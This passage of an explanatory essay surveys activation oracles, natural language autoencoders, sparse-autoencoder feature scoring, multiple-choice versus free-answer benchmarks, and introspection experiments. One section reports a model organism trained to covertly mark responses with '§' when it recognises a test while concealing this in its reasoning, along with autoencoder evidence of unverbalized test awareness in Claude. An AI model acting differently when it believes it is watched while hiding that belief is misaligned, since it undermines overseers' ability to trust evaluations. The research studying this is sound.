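Even if the 66% figure were exact, Fano's inequality would guarantee only about 0.55 bits of information about which option was correct. The open and multiple-choice tests also used different questions and scoring, so we can't attribute the whole gap between 5% and 66% to the list. The secret-word experiment is better evidence for the effect of a list, because only the answer format changed.

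About half of the oracle's free-text answers in one set of 77 were vague or generic, which makes them hard to grade. For example, it is hard to mark an answer wrong if it says only that the model is checking its calculation.

### Identical words, different activations

To test whether the oracle used anything beyond nearby words, the researchers wrote pairs of problems in which one version lacked a necessary fact, such as the dimensions of a swimming pool. They took phrases that could occur in a solution to either version, such as "That means we only need to", so that the tokens were identical but the activations came from different contexts. The oracle gave the same classification in 53 of 54 cases. It never identified the missing fact, and it reported missing information 59% of the time when nothing was missing.

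This failure might be partly due to Qwen3, which may not have detected that a fact was missing. In another experiment, the team changed an earlier step so that the model backtracked for a different reason, but kept the tokens whose activations the oracle received the same. The oracle sometimes updated its answer correctly, but only by repeating a keyword from just before those tokens. It also failed to predict arithmetic results before the model wrote them, repeatedly giving "10" and "12" even when the answer was −8,369.

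The oracles did better in two other tests. When the researchers pushed the model's activations slightly in a "pirate" direction, the oracle detected the change before a language model could detect anything odd in the output. The oracle also predicted neighbouring tokens in a chain of thought better than a language model given only the text of the selected segment. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed and wrongly added tokens, was 38% against 30% for the tokens after the segment and 45% against 20% for those before it.

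The steering result is good evidence that the oracle can use activations to detect something a text-only model misses. The success with neighbouring tokens is less encouraging, because the task matches 600,000 of the oracle's training examples and the ability gives the oracle another way to answer questions about a model's reasoning.

### Text inversion

Text inversion means recovering the input text from activations and answering from that text alone. Suppose a model processes a sentence about the United States, and we ask an activation reader which currency the model associates with the country. The reader could recover the words "United States" and supply "dollar" from its own training. The answer would be correct even if the model under study had no information about money.

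Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, checked whether existing tests could rule this out. They asked an ordinary copy of the model six kinds of factual question from earlier studies, giving it the original text instead of the activations. The table shows average accuracy.

| Method | Llama 3 | Ministral |
|---|---|---|
| Reader trained on LatentQA | 0.64 | 0.61 |
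| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Text only, no activations | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The text-only model matched the trained reader on Llama 3 and beat it on Ministral. A high score on these questions is therefore no evidence that the reader does more than recover the input text from the activations, though the result doesn't prove that the reader does this.

Li and colleagues then showed that inversion was feasible. They trained a separate model to reconstruct a text from Llama 3's activations in one layer, then gave the reconstruction and the question to an ordinary copy of Llama 3. This two-step method averaged 0.64 over the six kinds of question, compared with 0.61 for the trained reader on the same layer. So the activations contain a lot of recoverable content, as probes' high control-task scores suggested, but much of it is the text the researcher already has.

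A fairer test uses facts that only the model under study has learned. Li and colleagues invented people, fine-tuned a model on their biographies and gave it prompts about them. The trained reader got the country right 72% of the time when the facts suited the names, but 3% of the time after the team shuffled the facts between people. With invented countries, foods and sports, no method got any answers right, although the fine-tuned model had learned the facts. To reach 72%, the reader had probably used its own associations between names and countries.

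Patchscopes still seemed to work after the shuffling on two questions, scoring 24% for favourite sport and 27% for favourite board game. But the researchers, following earlier work, pasted the activation into each of the model's 32 layers and counted a success if any of the 32 outputs contained the answer. If a sport appears in only 1% of random outputs, at least one of 32 independent outputs will contain it 28% of the time. This is similar to choosing the best of five pictures in the image studies, but with more attempts. Li and colleagues also suspect that these scores come from the small number of common sports and games.

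The reader's own training can supply answers that are missing from the model under study. Li and colleagues trained the reader on facts about the invented people but did not train the other model on them. A faithful reader should have found nothing, but it answered between 12% and 45% of questions correctly, depending on the topic. Some of the correct answers may have been guesses, because each question had at most ten possible answers. Similarly, in the study of Qwen3, an oracle sometimes revealed more about topics that Chinese models censor when it received no activations than when it received them.

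*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* therefore recommends that every evaluation include a run without activations. This is a no-signal baseline, like the noise inputs that revealed the problem with the EEG-to-text models. It detects answers that come from the reader's own knowledge, but not text inversion, because the reader can't recover the text without activations. Detecting text inversion requires a text-only baseline or questions that can't be answered from the text.

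### What better training data changed

In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) blame part of the problem on the training questions. If a LatentQA question is about a detail that isn't in the activations, the oracle can reduce its training error only by guessing or being vague. Bauer and colleagues had a language model split a chain of thought in two and write a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part, but plausibly answerable from its activations.

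Bauer and colleagues also built AObench, a set of 11 tests for activation oracles designed to limit text inversion. One test presents identical tokens from different contexts, as in the swimming-pool experiment, and others measure vagueness and invented details. Replacing only the LatentQA questions raised the chance-adjusted score from 0.244 to 0.310. Adding activations from several layers, text written by the model under study and a stronger injection of the activations raised it to 0.435. The score for avoiding false details rose from 69% to 85%, and results on the identical-token test also improved. They still call the gains in capability marginal, but the gains in ease of use substantial.

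Their work also corrects some of the earlier pessimism. Oracles for Qwen models tend to answer "No" to any yes-or-no question, which can lower accuracy to 50% even if they give "Yes" a higher probability when that is the correct answer. On one test of detecting sycophantic chains of thought, the original oracle had an accuracy of 50% but an AUROC of 0.83. This bias can't fully explain the earlier result, because that result was also an AUROC. It was 0.60, though it came from only 20 prompts.

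On backtracking, the original oracle's explanations scored 1.26 out of 5 when it had only the final token's activation and 2.10 when it had activations from the last 50 tokens. The second score is still low, but it was higher than that of a language model given the full text. This comparison is stronger evidence against text inversion than the 15 multiple-choice questions, because the language model had all the text that the oracle might have recovered.

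Researchers can filter out many of an oracle's wrong answers without retraining it. Bauer and colleagues sampled ten answers to each secret-word question and kept an answer only if at least eight agreed. This discarded about 81% of the cases but raised accuracy from 47% to 94% on the rest.

A decoder can fail to name something that the activations contain. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained oracles on activations from models that were hiding a word. They expected each oracle to become especially good at naming its own model's word. In the setting with the clearest effect, an oracle trained on an ordinary model named the word 94% of the time, but oracles trained on a model hiding that word named it 35% of the time. A probe could still find the word in those oracles' own activations. Perhaps they learned to ignore a trace of the word because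 it was present throughout training and rarely helped with the answer.

### From activation to text and back

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method from Anthropic that needs neither questions nor labelled answers. A natural language autoencoder has two parts, both adapted from the model under study. A verbaliser takes one activation and writes a description of a few short passages. A reconstructor receives only the description and tries to produce the original activation. The team measures success as the fraction of variance explained:

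FVE = 1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

Here *h* is the original activation, *ĥ* is the reconstruction and *h̄* is the average activation. A reconstructor that always outputs the average scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1.

Both parts of the system are first trained on summaries in which Claude, Anthropic's language model, guesses what a model would be "thinking about" at the end of a text. This gives a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions and penalises it for straying too far from its initial style, which brings the FVE to between 0.6 and 0.8.

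Written explanations come closer to open recovery than the output of any other activation reader. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to English prompts. Descriptions of its activations mentioned Russian well before the reply began, so the team searched the training data for translated prompts with untranslated answers, and found them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that such a description is stronger evidence than an oracle's answer to "Does the model think the user is Russian?", because the question suggests the answer.

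The researchers also tested whether editing a description changed Claude's output. Claude was writing a couplet, and the description at the end of the first line pointed to a rhyme with "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and added the difference to Claude's own activations. The second line then ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time, so the description carried information that influences the output.

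The descriptions' factual claims are much less reliable. The team checked them against the original texts and found that about 64% of claims about the general theme were correct, compared with 28% of claims about named people and things and 24% of claims about details. The description of a text about Korean historical records named a real chronicle that the text did not mention. Scores on five tests with known answers improved during training, some only slightly. On text classification, the score for Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model given the original text would probably do well on all five tests, so they use them only to compare autoencoders.

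### Accurate reconstructions from false statements

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that successfully reconstructing an activation from its description shows only that the description contains enough information to identify the activation. Suppose the verbaliser writes "a passage about King Jungjong" for every text on Korean history, whether or not the text mentions him. The reconstructor can learn that this phrase goes with Korean history and produce a good reconstruction even when the description is false.

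Another group of researchers tested how far this can go with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They trained one autoencoder in the usual way and another on summaries that Claude had deliberately made false. A language model then judged whether each claim in the final descriptions was true of the original text.

| | Ordinary summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| FVE before reinforcement learning | 0.61 | 0.33 |
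| FVE after | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims before | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The autoencoder that started with false summaries reconstructed activations almost as well as the ordinary one, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible. The ordinary autoencoder's claims also became less accurate as its reconstructions improved. We therefore can't use a high FVE as evidence that a description is true.

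However, Claude's false summaries nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly, and that word matters a great deal for reconstruction. An autoencoder trained only on the final paragraph of each ordinary summary, which describes the end of the text, reached an FVE of 0.67. A few true fragments and a roughly correct theme may be enough for a good score. The experiment used one small model and limited data, and Anthropic's autoencoder for Opus 4.6 produced far more accurate descriptions. But its FVE was lower, at 0.61, so reconstruction scores don't rank the two autoencoders by accuracy.

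Anthropic's check for hidden codes would not catch this problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French, and the reconstructions became only slightly worse. That is good evidence against a code that depends on exact wording, but translation preserves a false claim about a Korean king as well as it preserves a true one. Deleting single claims was more informative. On average, removing a true claim worsened reconstruction more than removing a false one, although the effect was too noisy to verify individual claims. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) recommends judging each claim separately, and *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) scores confabulation separately from usefulness and writing quality.

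Claims about a model's beliefs are even harder to check, because there is no text to compare them with. Anthropic's autoencoder often described Claude as suspecting a test when Claude had not written that it suspected one. These descriptions became less common when the team made test prompts more realistic, and more common when the team steered Claude's activations towards awareness of testing. Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state differs between tests and ordinary use, but point out that it might represent the prompt's artificial wording rather than a belief that the model is being tested.

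In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained a model to add the symbol "§" to its response when it recognised a test, but not to say so in its written reasoning. The symbol gave them a known answer to check explanations against. They asked activation oracles whether the model believed it was "in evaluation or in deployment", using activations from before the symbol appeared. Even with only two options, the oracles did not reliably predict the symbol. The experiment did not include natural language autoencoders, so it does not show how reliable they are on this question.

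### Scoring explanations of single features

A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation into a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers call these directions features. To explain a feature, they often give a language model texts that activate it, and the model writes a short description, such as "plural nouns". A second language model, the judge, tests the description by using it to predict which new texts will activate the feature. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) defines the detection score as the share of texts for which this prediction is correct. In *Beyond Token Scale* (2026), the judge selects from eight texts, four of which activate the feature.

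If the inactive texts are a random sample, a description that is far too broad can score very well. Suppose a feature responds only to basketball injuries but is described as "sport". The judge will select all four active texts. If 5% of random texts are about sport, it will also reject 95% of the inactive ones, for a detection score of 97.5%. If the inactive texts are all about other sports, the score drops to 50%. Karvonen and colleagues kept feature explanations that scored above 80%, about 15,000 of every 20,000. The "sport" description would have passed that threshold on random texts.

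*Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) found that 101 different features in one existing set of explanations had the description "plural nouns". Each could get a high detection score, but nobody could tell from the description which feature it belonged to. A random guess among the 101 would be right about 1% of the time. The paper's simplest proposed correction is to divide the detection score by the number of features that share the description, which would reduce a score of 90% to less than 1%.

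Its stronger proposal takes the distractors from the features that are most often active in the same texts as the target. The judge then has to rate a text that activates the target above one that activates a similar feature instead. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a related design, with up to 50 random inactive texts and up to 50 in which a similar feature is active, and scores the two sets separately. A good description can still score low on the harder set if the dictionary contains two nearly identical features, because even a perfect description of one will fit the other.

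Even a test with harder distractors doesn't show whether a feature reflects anything the model learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models of many sizes and on copies with random weights. In many settings, explanations of the features scored about as well for the random models as for the trained ones. One likely reason is that even random layers preserve which word they received, as the probes of ELMo's random layers showed. An untrained network can therefore provide features that respond to a single word, and these are easy to describe accurately. Heap and colleagues recommend a random-model baseline as standard practice, along with measures of how abstract the features are.

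## Does choosing the right answer show that a model could produce it?

Many tests of language models are multiple-choice exams, where each question comes with a candidate set. People often cite a high score to claim that the model knows law or can do graduate-level chemistry. But users rarely supply a list of answers, so the claim is about what the model could write without one.

One school science question asks which object would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, one that releases heat. The options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. A pupil who knows the definition can work out that the answer is the engine, because it burns fuel. But a pupil who remembers only that the word has something to do with heat can rule out the refrigerator and the bottle, then guess between the other two with an even chance of being right.

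A model can also get the item right without using any science, because the engine is the only option that doesn't belong in a kitchen. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) report in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* that Gemini 2.5 Pro did this without seeing the question. When they replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is also a correct answer, the model picked the bottle as the odd one out and got the item wrong.

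All these ways of choosing "car engine" earn the same mark. Without the options, a pupil who knows the definition could still write "a car engine" or "a campfire", but one who relied on elimination could no longer use that method.

### Answering without the question

*Artifacts or Abduction* (Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger, 2024) tested whether four open models could answer questions from three popular benchmarks when shown only the options. In 11 of the 12 pairings of model and benchmark, the model beat a baseline that always picks the most common answer letter. The largest gain was on HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the most sensible continuation of a short passage. LLaMA-2 scored 58.5% without seeing the passage, 33 points above the baseline.

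The team tested several explanations. To check for memorisation, they gave the models the questions with blank options, or with the correct answer in all four places. Only a model that remembered the correct letter could succeed, and none did much better than the baseline. Showing the options one at a time lowered accuracy on two of the benchmarks, so the models had probably been comparing the options. Finally, the team had the models guess the missing question and answer it. In 43 cases, LLaMA-2 reached the correct answer this way with a question that fitted the options, and 42% of those questions meant the same as the original.

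Newer models can also answer from the options alone. In the 2025 study of 12 models, GPT-5 scored 55.7% on the school science questions this way. The researchers read 180 of the models' written chains of reasoning on these questions. When a model guessed the question and got the answer right, its guess matched the original 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it got the answer wrong. Balepur and colleagues therefore argue that success without the question is not always a flaw in the test or the model. That seems fair, since inferring the question from four options takes some knowledge of science. But the correct answer was always among the options, so these results are not evidence that a model could have produced it without them.

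A model can also learn to recognise correct answers by their style. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model on the answer options alone and tested it on unseen items.

| Benchmark | Options | Chance | Accuracy from options alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4 | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 10% | 41% |
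| SuperGPQA | 10 | 10% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10 | 10% | 51% |
| GoldenSwag | 4 | 25% | 93% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 2 | 50% | 83% |

MMLU-Pro was meant to be a harder version of MMLU, and GPT-4 Turbo wrote extra wrong answers to expand each list from four options to ten. Accuracy without the question rose slightly, even though longer lists should make the task harder. This is probably because the machine-written answers are easy to tell from the originals. HellaSwag has a similar weakness, because people wrote the correct endings and a model wrote the wrong ones. Other researchers selected a subset of HellaSwag, called GoldenSwag, to reduce such problems, yet the trained model scored higher on it than on the full set (93% against 87%).

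These figures show that many items can be solved without the ability the benchmark was designed to measure. They don't give the share of a model's score that comes from exploiting the options, because a model that could exploit them may not do so when it also has the question.

### Taking the options away

Chandak and colleagues propose answer matching as an alternative. The model under test receives only the question and writes an answer. A second model then decides whether this answer means the same as the reference answer, as "car engine" and "the engine of a car" do. The second model can do this without solving the problem itself.

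To test how well this works, the team used competition mathematics problems, where a program can check free answers reliably. They marked one model's work using several methods and measured how well each method agreed with the program using Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Method | Agreement with correct marks (π) |
|---|---|
| Answer matching with a large model | 0.98 |
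| Answer matching with a very small model | 0.97 |
| A large model judges the answer without a reference | 0.72 |
| The tested model judges each option separately | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |

In 85% of the errors in the multiple-choice marks, the model chose the right option but could not write the right answer. Judging each option separately put the model's accuracy at about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching. But at that level of accuracy, a π of 0.43 means the marks were wrong on more than a quarter of the questions. Two tests can therefore give a model similar overall scores but differ on which questions it can answer.

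The team also had people check free-form answers to questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Answer matching agreed with the human markers about as well as the markers agreed with each other. On GPQA-Diamond, accuracy fell by more than 20% across models when the answer options were removed, and the best model scored about 60%.

The ranking of models also changed. GPT-4.1 Nano, GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku moved up, while a version of Llama trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1 model fell considerably on MMLU-Pro, and WizardLM 2 fell on GPQA-Diamond. Differences in how well models eliminate wrong options could cause such changes. Suppose model A can write the answer to 60% of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest, while model B can write only 50% but can always narrow the rest down to two options. With four options per question, A scores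 70% and B scores 75%, even though A is better for anyone who needs a written answer.

Answer matching doesn't suit every question. Many exam questions make sense only with their options, and the exothermic one has too many correct answers for a single reference. Chandak and colleagues had to discard more than half of the questions, which left a larger share of science and mathematics questions. They didn't test whether a model could get credit for vague answers or for listing several at once. All of these models are from 2025 or earlier, so the drop may be larger or smaller for current ones.

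### Predicting a result or recognising it

BrainBench shows how a two-way choice can become a much broader claim. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) took 2023 abstracts from the *Journal of Neuroscience* and wrote an altered version of each. They kept the background and methods but changed the result, for example by turning a decrease into an increase. The task was to pick the real abstract. Fifteen language models averaged 81.4%, while 171 neuroscience experts averaged 63.4%. Experts who rated themselves in the top fifth for expertise on an item reached only 66.2%.

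The models never wrote a prediction. For each version, the team calculated the model's perplexity, which is a measure of how surprising a text is to the model:

PPL = exp[−(1/*t*) Σ log *p*(*x*ᵢ | all earlier text)]

Here *x*ᵢ is the *i*th piece of the text, *t* is the number of pieces, and *p* is the probability the model assigned to each piece before processing it. The version with the lower perplexity counted as the model's choice.

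Suppose a drug makes mice less fearful by acting on one brain region. In the altered abstract, it might make them more fearful. Both versions give the drug, the brain region and the fact that fear changes, so the reader only has to decide whether fear goes up or down. By Fano's inequality, the models' 81.4% accuracy on such a choice demonstrates about 0.3 bits of information about the result, and the experts' 63.4% demonstrates about 0.05. The models' lead is large, but both amounts are far less than a full description of an experiment's findings would require.

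Luo and colleagues took the obvious alternative explanations seriously:

- They looked for signs of memorisation by comparing each text's perplexity with how well an ordinary compression program could shrink it. The Gettysburg Address showed such signs but BrainBench did not.
- The models did no better on papers from early 2023, which were more likely to have appeared online before the models were trained.
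- A small model that the team trained from scratch, without preprints or the test items, also beat the experts.
- Accuracy fell sharply when the models saw only the sentences with the altered results, so they were using the rest of the abstract too.

These checks make memorisation an unlikely explanation. The last one also shows that the models were doing more than spotting awkward edits. But it doesn't show that they worked out the result from the methods. Scientists write the background of an abstract after they know how the study turned out, so an opening sentence about an unexplained side effect, for example, may hint at the result. The experts could read the same hints, so the hints would explain why the models did better only if models are better at using them.

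A later experiment is another reason to distinguish choosing from predicting. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) found that models trained on reversed text also excel at BrainBench. These models learn to predict text from what comes after it. They can evidently detect whether methods and results fit together, but they have not been trained to read the methods and then write the result.

Luo and colleagues describe the two-way choice as a step towards systems that generate possible results and judge how likely each one is. BrainBench supports the claim that models can often tell which of two given results is more likely, but the word "predicting" in the paper's title suggests that the models could also have named the result without being given the options.

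In *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly with 405 questions about experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. All the experiments came from studies that appeared after March 2025, and the models had no web access. About 40% of the questions were multiple choice, 32% required a written prediction and 28% required a number. The 15 models scored between 14% and 26% overall, and human experts scored about 20%. If each multiple-choice question has one correct option out of three or four, blind guessing on those questions would add 10 to 13 percentage points to the overall score.

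The models generally did best on multiple-choice questions and worst on questions that asked for a number. To make a fairer comparison, the team removed the options from the multiple-choice questions and asked for a written prediction instead. Accuracy fell for essentially every family of models, even though the questions covered the same experiments.

Some of that drop may come from stricter marking. A multiple-choice option can bundle several findings, and a model gets credit for all of them by picking one letter. In a written answer, it has to think of each finding and mention it. For example, a *SciPredict* question about fear in mice, written in free form from the start, has seven separate points that an answer should include. But having to think of each finding is also largely what makes prediction harder than recognition.

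On BrainBench, the models were more accurate when the difference in perplexity was larger. But on SciPredict, they were right about 20% of the time however confident they said they were. Human experts' accuracy on SciPredict rose from about 5% on questions they considered impossible to answer without running the experiment to about 80% on those they considered most feasible to answer without it.

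### Naming a concept or finding it on a list

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether Claude can report what is in its own activations. To get a vector that represents "dust", Lindsey recorded Claude's activations after a prompt such as "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average for other words. Lindsey then added the vector to Claude's activations during a different conversation and asked whether Claude detected an "injected thought" and, if so, what it was about. The conversation never mentioned dust, so Claude could not get the answer from the text.

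The injection also makes the model more likely to output "dust", so naming the concept is weaker evidence of detection than it seems. The model might output the word first and only then report an injected thought. Lindsey therefore counted a response as correct only if the model reported an injected thought before using the word, and then named the right concept. With the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time on 50 randomly chosen words. It reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without an injection.

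Claude had no list to choose from, so its correct answers are strong evidence that it can sometimes detect and name an injected concept, though it failed on most trials.

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, gave the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B a list of nine concepts to choose from. They injected a concept while the model processed the first part of a conversation, removed it, and then asked which one it had been. They read the model's preferences from the probabilities in one of its last layers rather than from its written answers. With the most successful of 24 prompts, the choices carried 1.66 of a possible 3.17 bits of information about the concept, roughly as much as a perfect choice among three options.

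The average doesn't show how much accuracy varied between targets. The model identified "programming" 99.9% of the time and "death" 89% of the time, but never identified "cats" or "bread". Always answering "programming" could explain the first figure, but those answers would provide zero bits of information about the target.

Lindsey's 20% and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' 1.66 bits come from different models and different ways of injecting concepts, so comparing them doesn't show how much the list helped. The secret-word experiment with activation oracles does show this.

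Noticing an injection is also easier than naming it. Lindsey injected random vectors, which stand for no particular concept, and at high strength Claude still reported an injected thought in 9 of 100 trials. The concepts it named followed no visible pattern. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) separates the two abilities by grading whether each claimed detection names the right concept, the wrong one or none in particular. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes evidence that models can tell something is unusual but often make up what it is. A yes-or-no test would count these answers as correct even when the named concept is made up.

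Training can narrow the gap. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* cites work by Rivera and Africa in which fine-tuned models detected up to 95.5% of injections and identified 71.2% of the concepts, with no false alarms. The test concepts were not in the training data.

### When choosing is the task

Sometimes the user already has a list of candidates and only needs a model to rank them. For example, a good ranking would save weeks of work for a chemist who has 13 possible reaction conditions and enough material to try three.

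*Science Prediction Universe* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests this skill on 116 sets of laboratory experiments. An AI agent receives the experimental details and ranks the candidates by a measured outcome, such as reaction yield. It has up to eight hours, a graphics processor and web access, but rules and automated checks are meant to stop it from looking up the answer. The score is a rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and averages 0 for random ones.

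In one task, GPT-6 Astra ranked 13 reactions that differed only in the base they used, and scored 0.75. This is far more demanding than choosing between two abstracts, because 13 items can be ordered in about six billion ways. Across the 100 public tasks, the best agent averaged 0.478. If predictions and outcomes were roughly normally distributed, an agent with that score would put about two in three pairs in the right order. A chemist who ran only its top-ranked reaction out of 13 would get a result about 0.8 standard deviations above the average, compared with 1.7 for a perfect ranking.

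That would be useful, but the problem is far from solved. The researchers chose the public tasks partly for their difficulty, judged mainly by GPT-6 Astra's scores in a pilot, so the average may understate how agents would do on ordinary experiments. They also tested agents on 16 private tasks, which were based on unpublished results and not selected using model scores. On these, 12 of the 13 agents did significantly better than random. The agents' rankings agreed with one another more than with the measurements (0.52 against 0.33), so a chemist shouldn't treat agreement among several models as independent confirmation.

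People may be a better source of a second opinion. On BrainBench, the difficulty of items for models correlated only weakly (0.15) with their difficulty for experts. Luo and colleagues therefore suggest that combining human and machine judgments could work better than using either alone. This would be useful even if the model could not have written the result itself.

### Tests with no options

Current models also do very well on some tests that provide no list of answers. FrontierMath Tier 4, from the research organisation Epoch AI, is a set of research-level mathematics problems whose answers are hard to guess. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on it in September 2026, according to *刚刚，GPT-6 Astra降世！AGI测试干到几乎满分* (李, 2026). The model had to supply each answer itself, so elimination and cues from answer options cannot explain that score.

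A correct final answer can still come from incomplete reasoning, for example if a model spots a pattern and doesn't prove that it continues. A computer-checked proof rules this out, because a program verifies every step. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes a benchmark of 68 problems that were still open in August 2026, so there was no known solution to copy or match. An AI system has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a language for writing computer-checked proofs. A coin toss would often pick the right verdict, since there are only two, but it would not produce a proof.

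AI systems have already written computer-checked proofs of open problems, so the weaknesses of multiple choice don't show that models can only choose. A multiple-choice score is weak evidence that a model could write the answer, and no evidence that it couldn't. Anyone planning to use a model to write answers also has to test that ability in the intended subject. GPT-6 Astra, for example, nearly completed FrontierMath Tier 4, but its average correlation on the public laboratory tasks was below 0.5.
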